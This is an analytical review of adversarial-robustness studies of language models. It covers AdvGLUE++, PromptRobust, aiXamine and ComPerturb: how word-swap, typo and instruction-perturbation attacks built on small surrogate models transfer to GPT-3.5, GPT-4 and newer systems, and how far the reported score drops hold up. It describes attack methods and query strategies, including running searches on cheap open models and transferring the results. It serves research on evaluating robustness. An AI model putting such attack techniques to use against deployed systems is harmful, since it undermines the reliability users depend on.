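The three surrogates were open models from 2023, which anyone could download and run. Alpaca-7B is a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuned on instruction data that its makers collected by prompting GPT-3.5. Vicuna-13B is a larger LLaMA, fine-tuned on chatbot conversations that users shared on the site ShareGPT. StableVicuna-13B is Vicuna trained further on human feedback.

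The older attacks needed one change to run on these models, because a chat model doesn't output a score for each label. Wang and colleagues had the attacks use the probability of each candidate label given the prompt instead. This probability comes from the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The prompt contains an instruction to judge a film review, followed by the review. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.046 as the next word and "negative" 0.004. The other 0.95 goes to openings such as "The" or "This". Dividing each label's probability by the sum of the two gives figures that behave like a classifier's confidence:

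$$\frac{0.046}{0.046+0.004} = 0.92 \qquad \frac{0.004}{0.046+0.004} = 0.08$$

If a word swap changes the raw probabilities to 0.018 and 0.022, the shares become 0.45 and 0.55 and the label flips.

The division makes the example easier to read, but Wang and colleagues describe their objective only in terms of the conditional probabilities. A search that only compares the two labels doesn't need the division, though it could affect importance scores. Suppose masking the word "cast" lowers the two labels' probabilities to 0.023 and 0.002, because the model has become more likely to start with "This". The raw probability of "positive" has halved, so "cast" looks important, but the share of "positive" in the two labels' total is still 0.92.

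The example also shows that the search can flip which label is more probable while the model's most probable first word is still "The". The flip therefore doesn't establish what answer the model would write in ordinary use. The tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 avoided this problem because they scored the written answers.

### What transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Wang and colleagues sampled from the same five GLUE tasks as AdvGLUE, in the same way. (MNLI has two versions, and the mismatched one, MNLI-mm, uses kinds of text absent from MNLI's training data.) They then ran five word-level attacks on these samples against each surrogate, which produced 42,017 texts, more than eight times as many as in AdvGLUE's test set. Many are variants of one another. For instance, the 5,701 QQP texts made against Vicuna come from 1,000 question pairs.

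The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with AdvGLUE for comparison. All rows except the last are for GPT-4.

| Task | AdvGLUE | Made against Alpaca | Made against Vicuna | Made against StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.92 | 77.17 | 84.56 | 78.58 |
| QQP | 92.18 | 23.14 | 68.76 | 51.02 |
| MNLI | 69.97 | 65.74 | 47.43 | 71.39 |
| MNLI-mm | 68.03 | 61.71 | 31.47 | 61.88 |
| QNLI | 80.16 | 57.51 | 76.40 | 65.43 |
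| RTE | 88.81 | 48.58 | 45.32 | 51.79 |
| GPT-4 average | 78.18 | 55.64 | 58.99 | 63.34 |
| GPT-3.5 average | 67.37 | 49.23 | 50.42 | 59.73 |

On film reviews, GPT-4 did better on the new texts than on AdvGLUE, whichever surrogate the attackers used. Almost all of the damage is in the tasks that compare two pieces of text, which are also the tasks where changing a single word is most likely to change the correct answer.

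Wang and colleagues conclude that texts made against Alpaca transfer best. The averages support this only because of QQP. Without that task, texts made against Vicuna are more damaging to both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 averages 57.0% on the Vicuna texts and 62.1% on the Alpaca texts, and GPT-3.5 averages 46.4% and 54.2%.

The size of the drop is also uncertain because the baseline appears to come from a different experiment. GPT-4's reported drop on Alpaca's texts is 31.97 points, which is exactly 87.61 minus 55.64, and 87.61% was GPT-4's clean average in the AdvGLUE experiment. The drops for the other surrogates fit the same baseline. AdvGLUE++ uses a different selection of samples, and their unaltered versions may have been easier or harder for GPT-4.

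Failures to follow the answer format explain very little of the fall. Answers outside the allowed labels made up, on average, at most 0.80% of GPT-4's responses and 3.56% of GPT-3.5's. The permitted answers often differed from the recorded ones.

### No attack was best against every surrogate

Four of the five attacks are familiar: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SememePSO. The fifth, SemAttack, looks for substitutes that are close to the original word in the model's embedding space. It then chooses a combination of swaps using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output. It therefore needs full access to the surrogate's internals.

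These are the attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the six test sets and over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Every wrong answer counts as a successful attack.

| Attack | Alpaca | Vicuna | StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAttack | 56.08 | 40.64 | 44.31 |
| BERT-Attack | 52.47 | 56.77 | 40.50 |
| SememePSO | 44.32 | 57.68 | 32.49 |
| TextFooler | 42.44 | 60.91 | 33.00 |
| TextBugger (typos) | 30.32 | 39.90 | 37.90 |

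TextFooler is the strongest attack with Vicuna as surrogate but nearly the weakest with StableVicuna, even though StableVicuna is just Vicuna with further training. SemAttack is strongest with Alpaca and StableVicuna but fourth with Vicuna. BERT-Attack ranks second or third with every surrogate in this table. The ranking for a single surrogate also depends on the victim model. With Alpaca's texts, BERT-Attack slightly outperformed SemAttack against GPT-4, by 52.32% to 50.88%, while SemAttack was clearly ahead against GPT-3.5.

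These averages weight each task equally, however many examples an attack produced for it, so some rest on very few texts. Wang and colleagues highlight BERT-Attack's 100% success rate against GPT-3.5 on MNLI-mm, with Vicuna as surrogate. That set contains 502 texts, and the published percentages for the five attacks fit a split of 457 from SemAttack, 17 from TextFooler, 13 from TextBugger, 11 from SememePSO and four from BERT-Attack. If this split is right, the 100% rate is based on only four texts. TextFooler's lead on Vicuna depends partly on similarly small groups, so the ranking in that column shouldn't carry much weight.

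### A score below chance

The strangest result is GPT-4's score of 23.14% on the QQP texts made against Alpaca, down from 91.87% on clean question pairs. It systematically contradicted the recorded labels, giving the opposite answer about 77% of the time. If the altered text had merely confused GPT-4, its score should have drifted towards the roughly 50% expected from random guessing on this yes-or-no task.

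GPT-3.5 scored almost the same, 24.62%. Two quite different things could produce such scores.

The edits can change the correct answer. Suppose a test item asks whether "How do I learn guitar?" and "What is the best way to learn guitar?" have the same meaning, and the recorded answer is "yes". BERT-Attack might replace "guitar" in one question with "violin". The correct answer is then "no", but the scorer marks it wrong because the recorded answer is still "yes". The search favours such edits because they also change Alpaca's answer, which the algorithm records as a success.

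The other possibility is that the models make the same mistake. Suppose the attack changes "learn guitar" to "acquire guitar". Most people would work out what the writer meant and still match the two questions, but Alpaca and GPT-4 may both treat any odd word as a difference in meaning. This might cause few errors on ordinary pairs. However, the search keeps only the altered pairs that Alpaca gets wrong, so the finished set could consist almost entirely of pairs that trigger this mistake. A below-chance score would then reflect real mistakes by GPT-4, though it would greatly exaggerate how often they occur.

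Several details bear on the choice. Wang and colleagues give percentages for each attack, and together with the total of 1,080 pairs they imply the following counts:

| Attack | Pairs | GPT-4 wrong | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (typos) | 147 | 75 (51%) | 77 (52%) |
| TextFooler | 221 | 170 (77%) | 158 (71%) |
| BERT-Attack | 115 | 81 (70%) | 80 (70%) |
| SememePSO | 208 | 157 (75%) | 153 (74%) |
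| SemAttack | 389 | 347 (89%) | 346 (89%) |

The typo results are evidence against the idea that changed labels explain all of GPT-4's apparent errors. AdvGLUE's annotators rejected only about 22% of the TextBugger examples they saw for film reviews. If the correct answer had changed for 22% of these pairs, and GPT-4 judged all of them as well as it judges clean pairs, it would appear wrong on about 27%, but it appeared wrong on 51%. Unless typos damage the meaning of questions much more than the sentiment of reviews, some of those errors must be real.

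The same calculation gives a similarly high figure for the whole set. If GPT-4 still judged 92% of the altered pairs correctly, the alterations would need to have changed the correct answer for about 82% of the pairs for it to score 23%. That is even higher than the rejection rate in AdvGLUE, where annotators rejected about 70% of the altered texts they saw for MNLI and QNLI.

GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on the QQP texts from all three surrogates, although it was six points better on clean pairs. Incorrect labels could explain this, because a more accurate model loses more points when the labels are wrong. RTE, another two-way task, also fits this explanation. GPT-4 scored 94.40% on its clean samples and between 45% and 52% on the AdvGLUE++ versions, which is what a good model would score if about half of the labels were no longer correct.

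Most likely, many of the word swaps changed the correct label, while some errors, most visibly among the typos, are shared mistakes. Human readers could determine the proportions by labeling the 1,080 pairs without seeing the recorded answers, with unaltered pairs mixed in to measure ordinary disagreement. The low score would reflect problems with the test set if most readers agreed with GPT-4, and problems with the model if they kept the original label. Counting the pairs labeled "same meaning" would also help, since changing one word can easily make two matching questions differ but will rarely make two different questions match.

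### What happens with a limit on changed words

Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, applied an automatic fidelity filter to AdvGLUE++ so that they could compare it fairly with their own attack, PromptAttack. The filter rejected any text with a word modification rate above 15%, AdvGLUE's limit for word-level changes. With the filter, the attack success rate of AdvGLUE++ against GPT-3.5 fell to 6.64%, compared with the 25.51% they measured for AdvGLUE.

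The 6.64% success rate for AdvGLUE++ against GPT-3.5 covers texts that the filter rejected, not only the acceptable ones. When the filter rejects a text, the scorer replaces it with the original sample and keeps it in the total. The success rate counts only samples that the model answered correctly before the change, so a restored original can't count as a success. The figure is therefore the share of texts that pass the filter multiplied by the success rate among those that pass.

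The same reported rate can correspond to very different success rates among the altered texts that pass the filter. In a hypothetical test, the model answers 100 samples correctly before they are altered. If the filter rejects 80 of the altered versions and seven of the remaining 20 mislead the model, the reported rate is 7%, but 35% of the surviving texts mislead it. If the filter rejects only 30 and seven of the remaining 70 mislead the model, the reported rate is still 7%, but only 10% of the surviving texts mislead it.

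Xu and colleagues also report the rates without the filter, in an appendix:

| Victim model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ unfiltered | AdvGLUE++ with the 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.51% | 39.23% | 6.64% |
| Llama2-7B | 37.58% | 40.44% | 9.77% |
| Llama2-13B | 40.76% | 46.56% | 10.36% |

With the filter, the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 39.23% to 6.64%, so about one in six of the texts that misled the model had no more than 15% of their words changed. The share was smallest for RTE, where the success rate fell from 51.78% to 4.17%. These rates don't show how often the texts that passed the filter misled GPT-3.5, because that also depends on how many unsuccessful texts the filter rejected.

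The comparison with AdvGLUE is also uneven. Xu and colleagues filtered AdvGLUE++ and counted each rejected text as a failed attack. They left AdvGLUE unfiltered, on the grounds that its makers had already curated it, so every text in it had a chance to succeed. Without the filter, AdvGLUE++ damaged all three models' performance more than AdvGLUE did. This agrees with the earlier finding for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it is open to the same doubt about validity.

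Xu and colleagues consider the unfiltered rates meaningless. They point to AdvGLUE++ texts with a BERTScore below 0.85, which they argue had changed significantly in meaning. (BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts by matching the embeddings of their words.) This is a good reason to distrust the 39.23%, but the 15% limit on changed words is a crude correction. It rules out even one perfect synonym in a six-word sentence, yet allows "guitar" to become "violin" in a longer one. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of changed words and whether people kept the original label, so the limit may have removed valid and invalid examples about equally.

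### Scores in 2025

If AdvGLUE++ measured a weakness in the models of 2023, better models should have reduced it. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) ran both collections on models current in April 2025, as part of a testing platform built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Their set of 38,054 AdvGLUE++ items is the size of the full collection without MNLI-mm, and their instructions are nearly identical to the plain ones Wang and colleagues used, so the results are roughly comparable. For this comparison, the rows for the 2023 models combine the results for the three surrogates, weighted by the number of texts.

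| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | AdvGLUE++ average | AdvGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 79.8 | 57.3 | 63.4 | 65.0 | 49.2 | 62.9 | 80.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 69.2 | 60.5 | 49.4 | 60.1 | 50.9 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 78.5 | 45.5 | 60.9 | 59.8 | 43.1 | 57.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 | 47.8 | 55.7 | 75.6 |
| Grok 3 | 80.5 | 48.8 | 27.9 | 72.1 | 46.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 |
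| ChatGPT-4o | 77.9 | 48.9 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 46.7 | 54.1 | 71.1 |

None of the four newer models reached the AdvGLUE++ average of even GPT-3.5. (The last column is less comparable, because Deniz and colleagues used 576 AdvGLUE items and the 2023 models took the hidden test set.)

These models are unlikely to have understood English questions less well than GPT-3.5 did. On QQP and RTE, models from four companies all scored between 43% and 50%. On AdvGLUE's versions of the same tasks, which human annotators had checked, they scored between 72% and 76% on QQP and between 88% and 91% on RTE. A large share of wrong labels would explain this pattern well, because it would limit the score of any competent model. The comparison is imperfect, since the AdvGLUE texts were also made against older surrogates and may be easier for a chat model.

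Scores close to 50% could also come from guessing. Individual answers would help distinguish guessing from wrong labels, because models that guess disagree with one another on about half of the items, while models that answer correctly but are scored against wrong labels "fail" on the same items. Deniz and colleagues publish individual responses on their website, so someone could check this without querying the models again. Models could also agree because they make the same mistakes, so people would still need to read a sample of the disputed items.

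Film reviews allow a somewhat better test, because Deniz and colleagues also gave the models SST-2 sentences with misspellings and extra spaces that were random rather than chosen by an algorithm to cause errors. The four models scored between 92% and 95% on these, 13 to 18 points above their SST-2 scores on AdvGLUE++. The same gap was 14 points for GPT-4 in 2023 and had not narrowed after two years of model development. Either the attacks made against small LLaMA models still worked on much newer systems, or roughly the same invalid examples lowered all the models' scores.

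Deniz and colleagues single out ChatGPT-4o as susceptible to adversarial attacks, especially those based on MNLI. It scored 35.8% on the AdvGLUE++ version of that task, where guessing among "yes", "maybe" and "no" would give about a third. But they report no scores on the unaltered MNLI samples, so readers can't tell how much of the result is due to the altered words. The four models' scores also varied far more on MNLI, from 27.9% to 60.9%, than on the two-way tasks, possibly because the models differ in how readily they answer "maybe".

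The lack of a baseline matters even more for the smaller models. Two Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuned on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, averaged under 8% across the two collections. The 14-billion-parameter version got none of AdvGLUE's SST-2 or RTE items right. Deniz and colleagues suggest that the reasoning data made the models less robust. But scores near zero on tasks with two possible answers suggest answers in the wrong format, as they did for the Qwen2 model that Liu and colleagues tested. Models trained to write out their reasoning first are likely to have this problem. The 14-billion-parameter model also scored only 38.6% on the film reviews with random misspellings, so it was already failing on text that had not been attacked.

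## Changing the words of the instruction instead of the sample

AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ alter the text a model has to judge, but not the instruction. Zhu and colleagues instead kept every film review and question pair intact and ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack and five other attacks on the instruction. They first called their benchmark PromptBench and later renamed it PromptRobust. PromptBench is now the name of the software library that runs it. BERT-Attack lowered the models' scores by a third on average. Much of that drop came from two models that were already poor at the tasks, and some of the altered instructions no longer describe the task.

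### One change for a whole dataset

Attacking samples requires a separate search for each text, because the word substitutions that fool a model on one review don't work on the next. When attackers change the instruction instead, they look for a single change that lowers the model's performance the most across a dataset.

Zhu and colleagues compare this with a universal perturbation in image recognition, a single pattern that makes a classifier fail on most of the pictures it is added to. In both cases, a change that causes errors on only a few inputs is nearly useless. Unlike the image pattern, which alters every picture, an altered instruction leaves the samples unchanged.

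A search also needs a graded signal to measure whether it is getting closer. For a single review, that signal was the model's confidence, which a written answer doesn't include. An attack on the instruction can use accuracy over many samples instead. In the code example in PromptBench's *Prompt Attack*, the search scores each candidate instruction by the share of samples that the model answered correctly. If removing one word lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% and removing another lowers it to 88%, the first word matters more. The attacker needs only the written answers, so the method works on a model like ChatGPT that runs on someone else's servers.

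Attacking the instruction requires a pass over the data for every candidate. Zhu and colleagues needed about 100 passes, on average, to produce one altered prompt. With the 872 samples they used from SST-2, that comes to 87,200 calls to the model. TextFooler needed 166 queries to attack a one-sentence review, so attacking the instruction takes over 500 times as many queries in total, but only about 100 per review. To reduce the number of calls to ChatGPT and GPT-4, Zhu and colleagues used only 200 samples from each GLUE dataset.

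The code example also computes the final loss on the same samples that guided the search. If the main experiments did the same, the reported losses are probably somewhat too high, because the lowest of a hundred scores on 200 samples will be low partly by luck. Some of the loss would disappear on new samples. An altered instruction is dangerous mainly because people would reuse it on new samples, so a separate test set would have been worth the extra calls.

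### The prompts and the limits on the edits

The 13 datasets cover eight tasks. Eight of the datasets come from GLUE and include tests of sentiment, grammar, duplicate questions and inference. The other five are the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the reading test SQuAD V2, two translation sets and a set of mathematics problems.

Zhu and colleagues wrote two kinds of instruction. A task-oriented instruction describes the job, while a role-oriented one begins with something like "In the role of a sentiment analysis tool". They wrote each kind with and without three worked examples, which made four prompt types. For each pair of model and dataset, they took the three prompts of each type that scored best before any attack, 12 in all, and ran seven attacks on each, producing 84 altered prompts. They tested T5-large, UL2 and ChatGPT on all 13 datasets, but Vicuna and Llama2 on only nine, because the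 output of those two models on the other four was meaningless even with unaltered prompts. Across all 57 pairs, there were 4,788 altered prompts.

Only 1,368 of these come from the two word-substitution attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. TextBugger and DeepWordBug introduce misspellings. CheckList adds a random string of letters and digits to the end of the prompt, and StressTest adds a pointless phrase such as "and true is true". For the Semantic attack, the experimenters had GPT-4 write versions of a prompt in six other languages, then translated these into English with Google Translate.

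For TextFooler, a replacement word needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the original, a looser requirement than the 0.7 that Jin and colleagues had used on samples. The whole prompt also had to keep a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, measured with a sentence encoder. For BERT-Attack, this minimum was 0.8.

The code example uses the instruction "As a sentiment classifier, determine whether the following text is 'positive' or 'negative'", followed by a short request to classify. The attack can change any word except the two labels and the placeholder for the review. That leaves 15 words, including "sentiment", "classifier" and "determine", which together describe most of the task.

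### The performance drop rate

Zhu and colleagues score classification by accuracy, reading comprehension by F1 (the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one) and translation by BLEU (the overlap with a reference translation). To compare drops in score across these tasks, they use the performance drop rate, which is 1 minus the ratio of the score with the altered prompt to the score with the original prompt.

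A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 gives 1 − 0.60/0.90 = 0.33, so the model lost a third of its score. A rise from 0.10 to 0.17 gives 1 − 0.17/0.10 = −0.70. The seven-point gain looks more than twice as large as the thirty-point loss because it starts from a much lower score. Losses can't exceed 1, which is the value when the score falls to zero, but gains have no limit. One prompt that greatly raises a low score can therefore cancel out many that do harm.

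### What the seven attacks did

PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard* gives the average performance drop rate for each model and attack. It lists no model newer than GPT-4.

| Model | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | CheckList | StressTest | Semantic | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
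| Llama2 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| T5-large | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| UL2 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 | – |

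BERT-Attack did the most damage to every model. TextFooler did the second most, except on Vicuna, where TextBugger's typos did slightly more. The gap in damage between word swaps and misspellings was widest for the two OpenAI models. ChatGPT lost about a third of its score to each of the word-level attacks and 14% or less to typos. GPT models similarly recovered from typos in the AdvGLUE samples.

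The paper's introduction puts the average loss from word-level attacks at 39%, but its results section gives 33%, which is the table's average for BERT-Attack. The difference may come from the method of averaging, since weighting each model's BERT-Attack rate by the number of datasets it was tested on gives about 39%. Either figure depends heavily on Vicuna and Llama2. The other four models lost an average of about 25% to BERT-Attack and 21% to TextFooler.

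Worked examples seem to protect a prompt from attacks. Without them, the average drop rate over all attacks was 0.33 for task-oriented prompts and 0.34 for role-oriented ones. With them, it was 0.21 for both. The examples may help a model infer the task when the instruction is damaged. However, Llama2 later showed the opposite pattern under a different attack. The benefit varied by dataset. For task-oriented prompts, the drop rate on QQP fell from 0.43 to 0.16, while on WNLI, a small inference test, it stayed about the same (0.36 and 0.37). Giving the model a role made no real difference.

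Zhu and colleagues also looked for words that make an instruction robust. With T5-large on the grammar test, prompts containing "acting" or "detection" tended to be robust, while those containing "analyze" or "assess" tended to be vulnerable. On a test of duplicate sentences, the robust and vulnerable prompts shared most of their vocabulary, so the researchers found no usable rule. Larger models were not always more robust either. T5-large, the smallest model in the table at 0.8 billion parameters, lost less performance than ChatGPT did.

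### Weak models look the most fragile

Vicuna had a high drop rate of 0.69 under attacks on instructions, but its accuracy was already low before the attacks. With clean instructions, it averaged 21% on SST-2, where guessing would get about half right. It must often have given an answer that the scorer couldn't match to either label.

Vicuna's drop rate on SST-2 was 0.83, about five times ChatGPT's 0.17, but it probably lost less than five times as many percentage points of accuracy. ChatGPT started from 93%, so it lost about 16 points. Vicuna lost about 18 points if it started from 21%. Its starting accuracy was probably higher, because the attacked prompts were its best ones. If it started from 40%, it lost 33 points, about twice ChatGPT's loss.

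The results for Llama2 follow the same pattern. On the three datasets where its clean accuracy was above 50%, its drop rates were between 0.24 and 0.38. On the six where it scored below 50%, they averaged about 0.6. These higher rates could reflect real fragility, since a model that barely manages a task with a good instruction may well be easier to disrupt. But the drop rate can't separate fragility from poor ability at the task, so a second column showing percentage points lost would have been useful.

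A large drop rate can reflect a change in only a few answers. In mathematics, ChatGPT's drop rate was 0.33, the highest of its 13 drop rates. It solved only 13% of the 160 problems with clean instructions, or about 21, so losing a third of its score meant getting about seven more wrong.

### GPT-4 saw only second-hand attacks

GPT-4's average of 0.08 ties with UL2's as the lowest in the table, but Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on prompts that the attacks had produced against ChatGPT, rather than running a search against GPT-4 itself. They acknowledge that weak transfer might explain its apparent robustness.

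The average also combines small and large losses. Misspellings, added strings and back-translated prompts barely affected GPT-4, but the BERT-Attack prompts made for ChatGPT still lowered GPT-4's score by 27%, compared with 34% for ChatGPT itself. TextFooler prompts lowered it by 18%, a little over half of ChatGPT's loss. These are large losses for prompts that a search had fitted to a different model.

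They are also much larger than the effects of the same kind of prompts on other models. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues took the most damaging prompts found against one model and gave them to another. The BERT-Attack prompts found against ChatGPT lowered T5-large's score by 5%, and UL2's and Vicuna's by 8% each. The makers of these versions of T5-large and UL2 fine-tuned them on Flan, a large collection of language tasks with instructions, so they may recognise a familiar task from the layout of the prompt even when the wording is damaged. GPT-4 and ChatGPT come from the same company and may process prompts in similar ways. The results don't show which of these matters more.

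Attacks transferred better in the other direction. BERT-Attack prompts made against T5-large lowered ChatGPT's score by 18%, more than half the drop from a direct attack. T5-large is small enough to query with little compute, so an attacker could run the compute-intensive part of the search on it.

Vicuna's results were erratic. Prompts that BERT-Attack had built against T5-large gave Vicuna an average drop rate of −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Taken literally, that average means the attack more than doubled Vicuna's score. A few near-zero starting scores can produce such an average, since a rise from 1% to 30% counts as a drop rate of −29.

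#### Altering the instruction and the sample together

Zhu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 altered instructions together with samples from AdvGLUE. These are its accuracies in per cent, for the two word-level attacks and for CheckList:

| Instruction | Samples | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 96.10 | 78.23 | 81.05 | 64.50 | 87.54 | 81.48 |
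| Clean | AdvGLUE | 63.51 | 70.51 | 63.64 | 62.84 | 74.07 | 66.91 |
| TextFooler | AdvGLUE | 2.03 | 1.28 | 46.28 | 4.05 | 0.00 | 10.73 |
| BERT-Attack | AdvGLUE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 27.27 | 24.32 | 71.60 | 24.64 |
| CheckList | AdvGLUE | 69.59 | 66.67 | 57.85 | 56.08 | 72.84 | 64.61 |

Altering the samples lowered GPT-4's score by about 15 points, and altering the instruction as well, with TextFooler, lowered it by another 56. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of attack reinforce each other.

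Guessing on SST-2 or RTE would get about half the answers right, so the zeros need a different explanation. A score of 0.00% means either that GPT-4 reversed the labels every time or that it answered in a form the scorer rejected. The second is more likely, since PromptBench's example scorer counts anything other than the exact label as wrong. If an instruction no longer made clear that the answer should be one of two words, GPT-4 would then score zero even if it understood every review. BERT-Attack's instruction for RTE did almost no harm, so the outcome seems to depend on whether a particular rewording obscured the request for a label.

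### Do the altered instructions still describe the task?

The drop rates show that models do worse with the altered prompts. They count as evidence of a weakness only if a person would still know what to do. Zhu and colleagues print several altered prompts, four of them with the verdicts of human judges:

| Dataset | Original wording | Altered wording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | "choose between 'positive' and 'negative' to describe its sentiment" | "pause between 'positive' and 'negative' to describe its thoughtful" | Unacceptable |
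| MMLU | "provide your response to the multiple-choice question" | "prescribes your rebuttal to the multiple-choice item" | Unacceptable |
| Mathematics | "mathematical question associated with" | "mathematical answer along with" | Acceptable |
| CoLA (grammar) | "decide if it is grammatically correct" | "deciRe if it is grammXatically correct" | Acceptable |

Readers can easily correct the misspellings in the grammar prompt. The mathematics prompt is strange to accept, because it asks the model to resolve an answer instead of a question. In another mathematics prompt, TextFooler changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the address". "Address" can mean a reply in some old-fashioned uses, which is presumably why the substitution passed the similarity limits, but few people would read it that way in a prompt.

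Zhu and colleagues describe the altered prompts as at least 85% acceptable to humans. Five volunteers compared 100 altered prompts with their originals and judged whether the meaning was the same. The 85% is the share of judgements that the meaning was the same, averaged over all volunteers and attacks.

That average is a poor guide to word substitution because it also covers misspellings and back-translation. If the judges had accepted 95% of the prompts from the three misspelling and back-translation attacks and only 70% from TextFooler and BERT-Attack, the average would still be 85%. The volunteers could also see the original prompt, which makes it much easier to tell that "address" stands for "answer", while a model gets only the altered version. A stricter test would give people only the altered instruction and a few samples, and check whether they did the right task.

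The first version of the paper reported an acceptance rate of 70%. All four models that have their own attacks in both versions show the same drop rates on the GLUE tasks, so better prompts probably don't explain the later rise in acceptance. Zhu and colleagues may have repeated the study or counted the judgements differently.

They also recalculated the results without the prompts that human judges had rejected. These results are best compared with the averages in the first version of the paper, because the two tables match in every column that the removal did not affect. TextFooler's average drop rate fell from 0.33 to 0.29, and BERT-Attack's from 0.35 to 0.31. The largest change was on QNLI, where BERT-Attack's rate fell from 0.56 to 0.45. On these figures, the rejected prompts account for about an eighth of the average drop.

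It isn't clear which prompts the recalculation removed, though. Each attack produced 576 prompts in the first version, and a sample of 100 spread evenly over the five attacks in the human study would include about 20 from TextFooler. Even if the volunteers had rejected all 20 and each had reduced a model's score to zero, removing them would lower the average by only about 0.02, but it fell by 0.04. Either somebody must have judged many more prompts or some rule must have extended the volunteers' verdicts to other prompts, and the appendix describes neither.

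### What the attention pictures can establish

To explain the errors, Zhu and colleagues coloured the words of a prompt according to how much "attention" the model gave them. When the instruction is clean, the strongest colour falls on words that express the reviewer's opinion, such as "lazy" or "awful", but it moves to the altered words when the instruction is changed. For example, when DeepWordBug turned "determine" into "Qetermine", the colour shifted from "awful" to the typo. They conclude that altered prompts divert the model's attention from the text it should be judging.

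The colours show how much each word affects the model's error, not the model's internal attention weights. One method measures how sharply the error would change if a word's representation changed slightly. The other deletes each word and records how much the error changes, which is almost the same as the importance score that guides the attacks. TextFooler and BERT-Attack change the most influential words first, which partly explains why the pictures show the altered words strongly influencing the answer.

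The scale is also relative, with the most influential word in each prompt scored 1 and the least influential scored 0. The score for "awful" could therefore fall because the typo became more influential, even if "awful" affected the answer as much as before.

The choice of examples is a bigger problem. The main pictures show only samples that the model got right with the clean instruction and wrong with the altered one. If the colours moved in the same way for samples that the model still got right, the shift couldn't have caused the errors. Zhu and colleagues also print a few cases where adding "and true is true" led to a correct answer, and they explain these by saying that the model focused more sharply on the relevant words. This kind of explanation is fitted to each outcome after the fact, so it can't predict whether an alteration will lead to a right or wrong answer. Restoring one altered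 word at a time and checking which answers recover would give better evidence of the cause.

### Splitting the prompt into parts

PromptRobust treats an instruction as one piece of text, but prompts for real work often have several parts. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, tested whether some parts are more fragile than others. Their method, ComPerturb, alters one part at a time, and they ran it on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Qwen2.5-14B, LLaMA3.3-70B and Gemma3-12B.

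ComPerturb first uses a language model to sort each sentence of a prompt into one of five components: the role the model should play, the directive (the core request), additional information, the output format and worked examples. It then edits a single component by inserting special characters, deleting words, replacing words with synonyms, rewriting a sentence or removing the whole component. The four datasets contain 1,000 prompts each, and their tasks are checking answers to biomedical questions, translating Latin, counting the steps needed to strengthen a password and writing Python code.

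The synonym edit is much cruder than TextFooler. It replaces 10% of the words in a component with WordNet synonyms, and Zheng and colleagues do not describe searching for the most harmful replacements. The results therefore show how models react to more or less arbitrary synonyms.

Averaged over the five models, ComPerturb's best success rate was 64% on the biomedical questions, 81% on translation, 74% on passwords and 66% on code. The corresponding rates for PromptRobust's attacks were 47%, 72%, 55% and 36%.

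An attack counts as successful if the output lacks the correct answer. For translation, the output must score below 20 on BLEU, and for code, GPT-4o judges whether the attack succeeded. The success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of all samples, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the models failed with clean prompts. The closest thing to a baseline is a control group whose edits avoid the meaningful components. The next table averages the published rates over the five models and four datasets, before any filtering.

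| Component altered | Special characters | Synonyms | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 52.2% | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Directive | 60.4% | 59.7% | 84.7% |
| Additional information | 54.8% | 55.2% | 61.8% |
| Output format | 52.8% | 53.6% | 54.6% |
| Worked examples | 52.7% | 53.2% | 54.8% |
| Control | 54.2% | 54.7% | 61.4% |

Synonyms in the control group "succeeded" 54.7% of the time, so most of the successes must be tasks that the models would have failed anyway. Synonyms in the directive raised the rate five points above the control, and those in the additional information raised it half a point. Synonyms in the other three components gave lower rates than the control, although Zheng and colleagues write that the control group has the lowest success rates.

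They also conclude that changes of meaning, such as synonyms and rewritten sentences, do more harm than surface changes such as special characters. Before filtering, the five components average 54.7% for synonyms, 55.3% for rewritten sentences and 54.6% for special characters. These differences are too small to support the claim.

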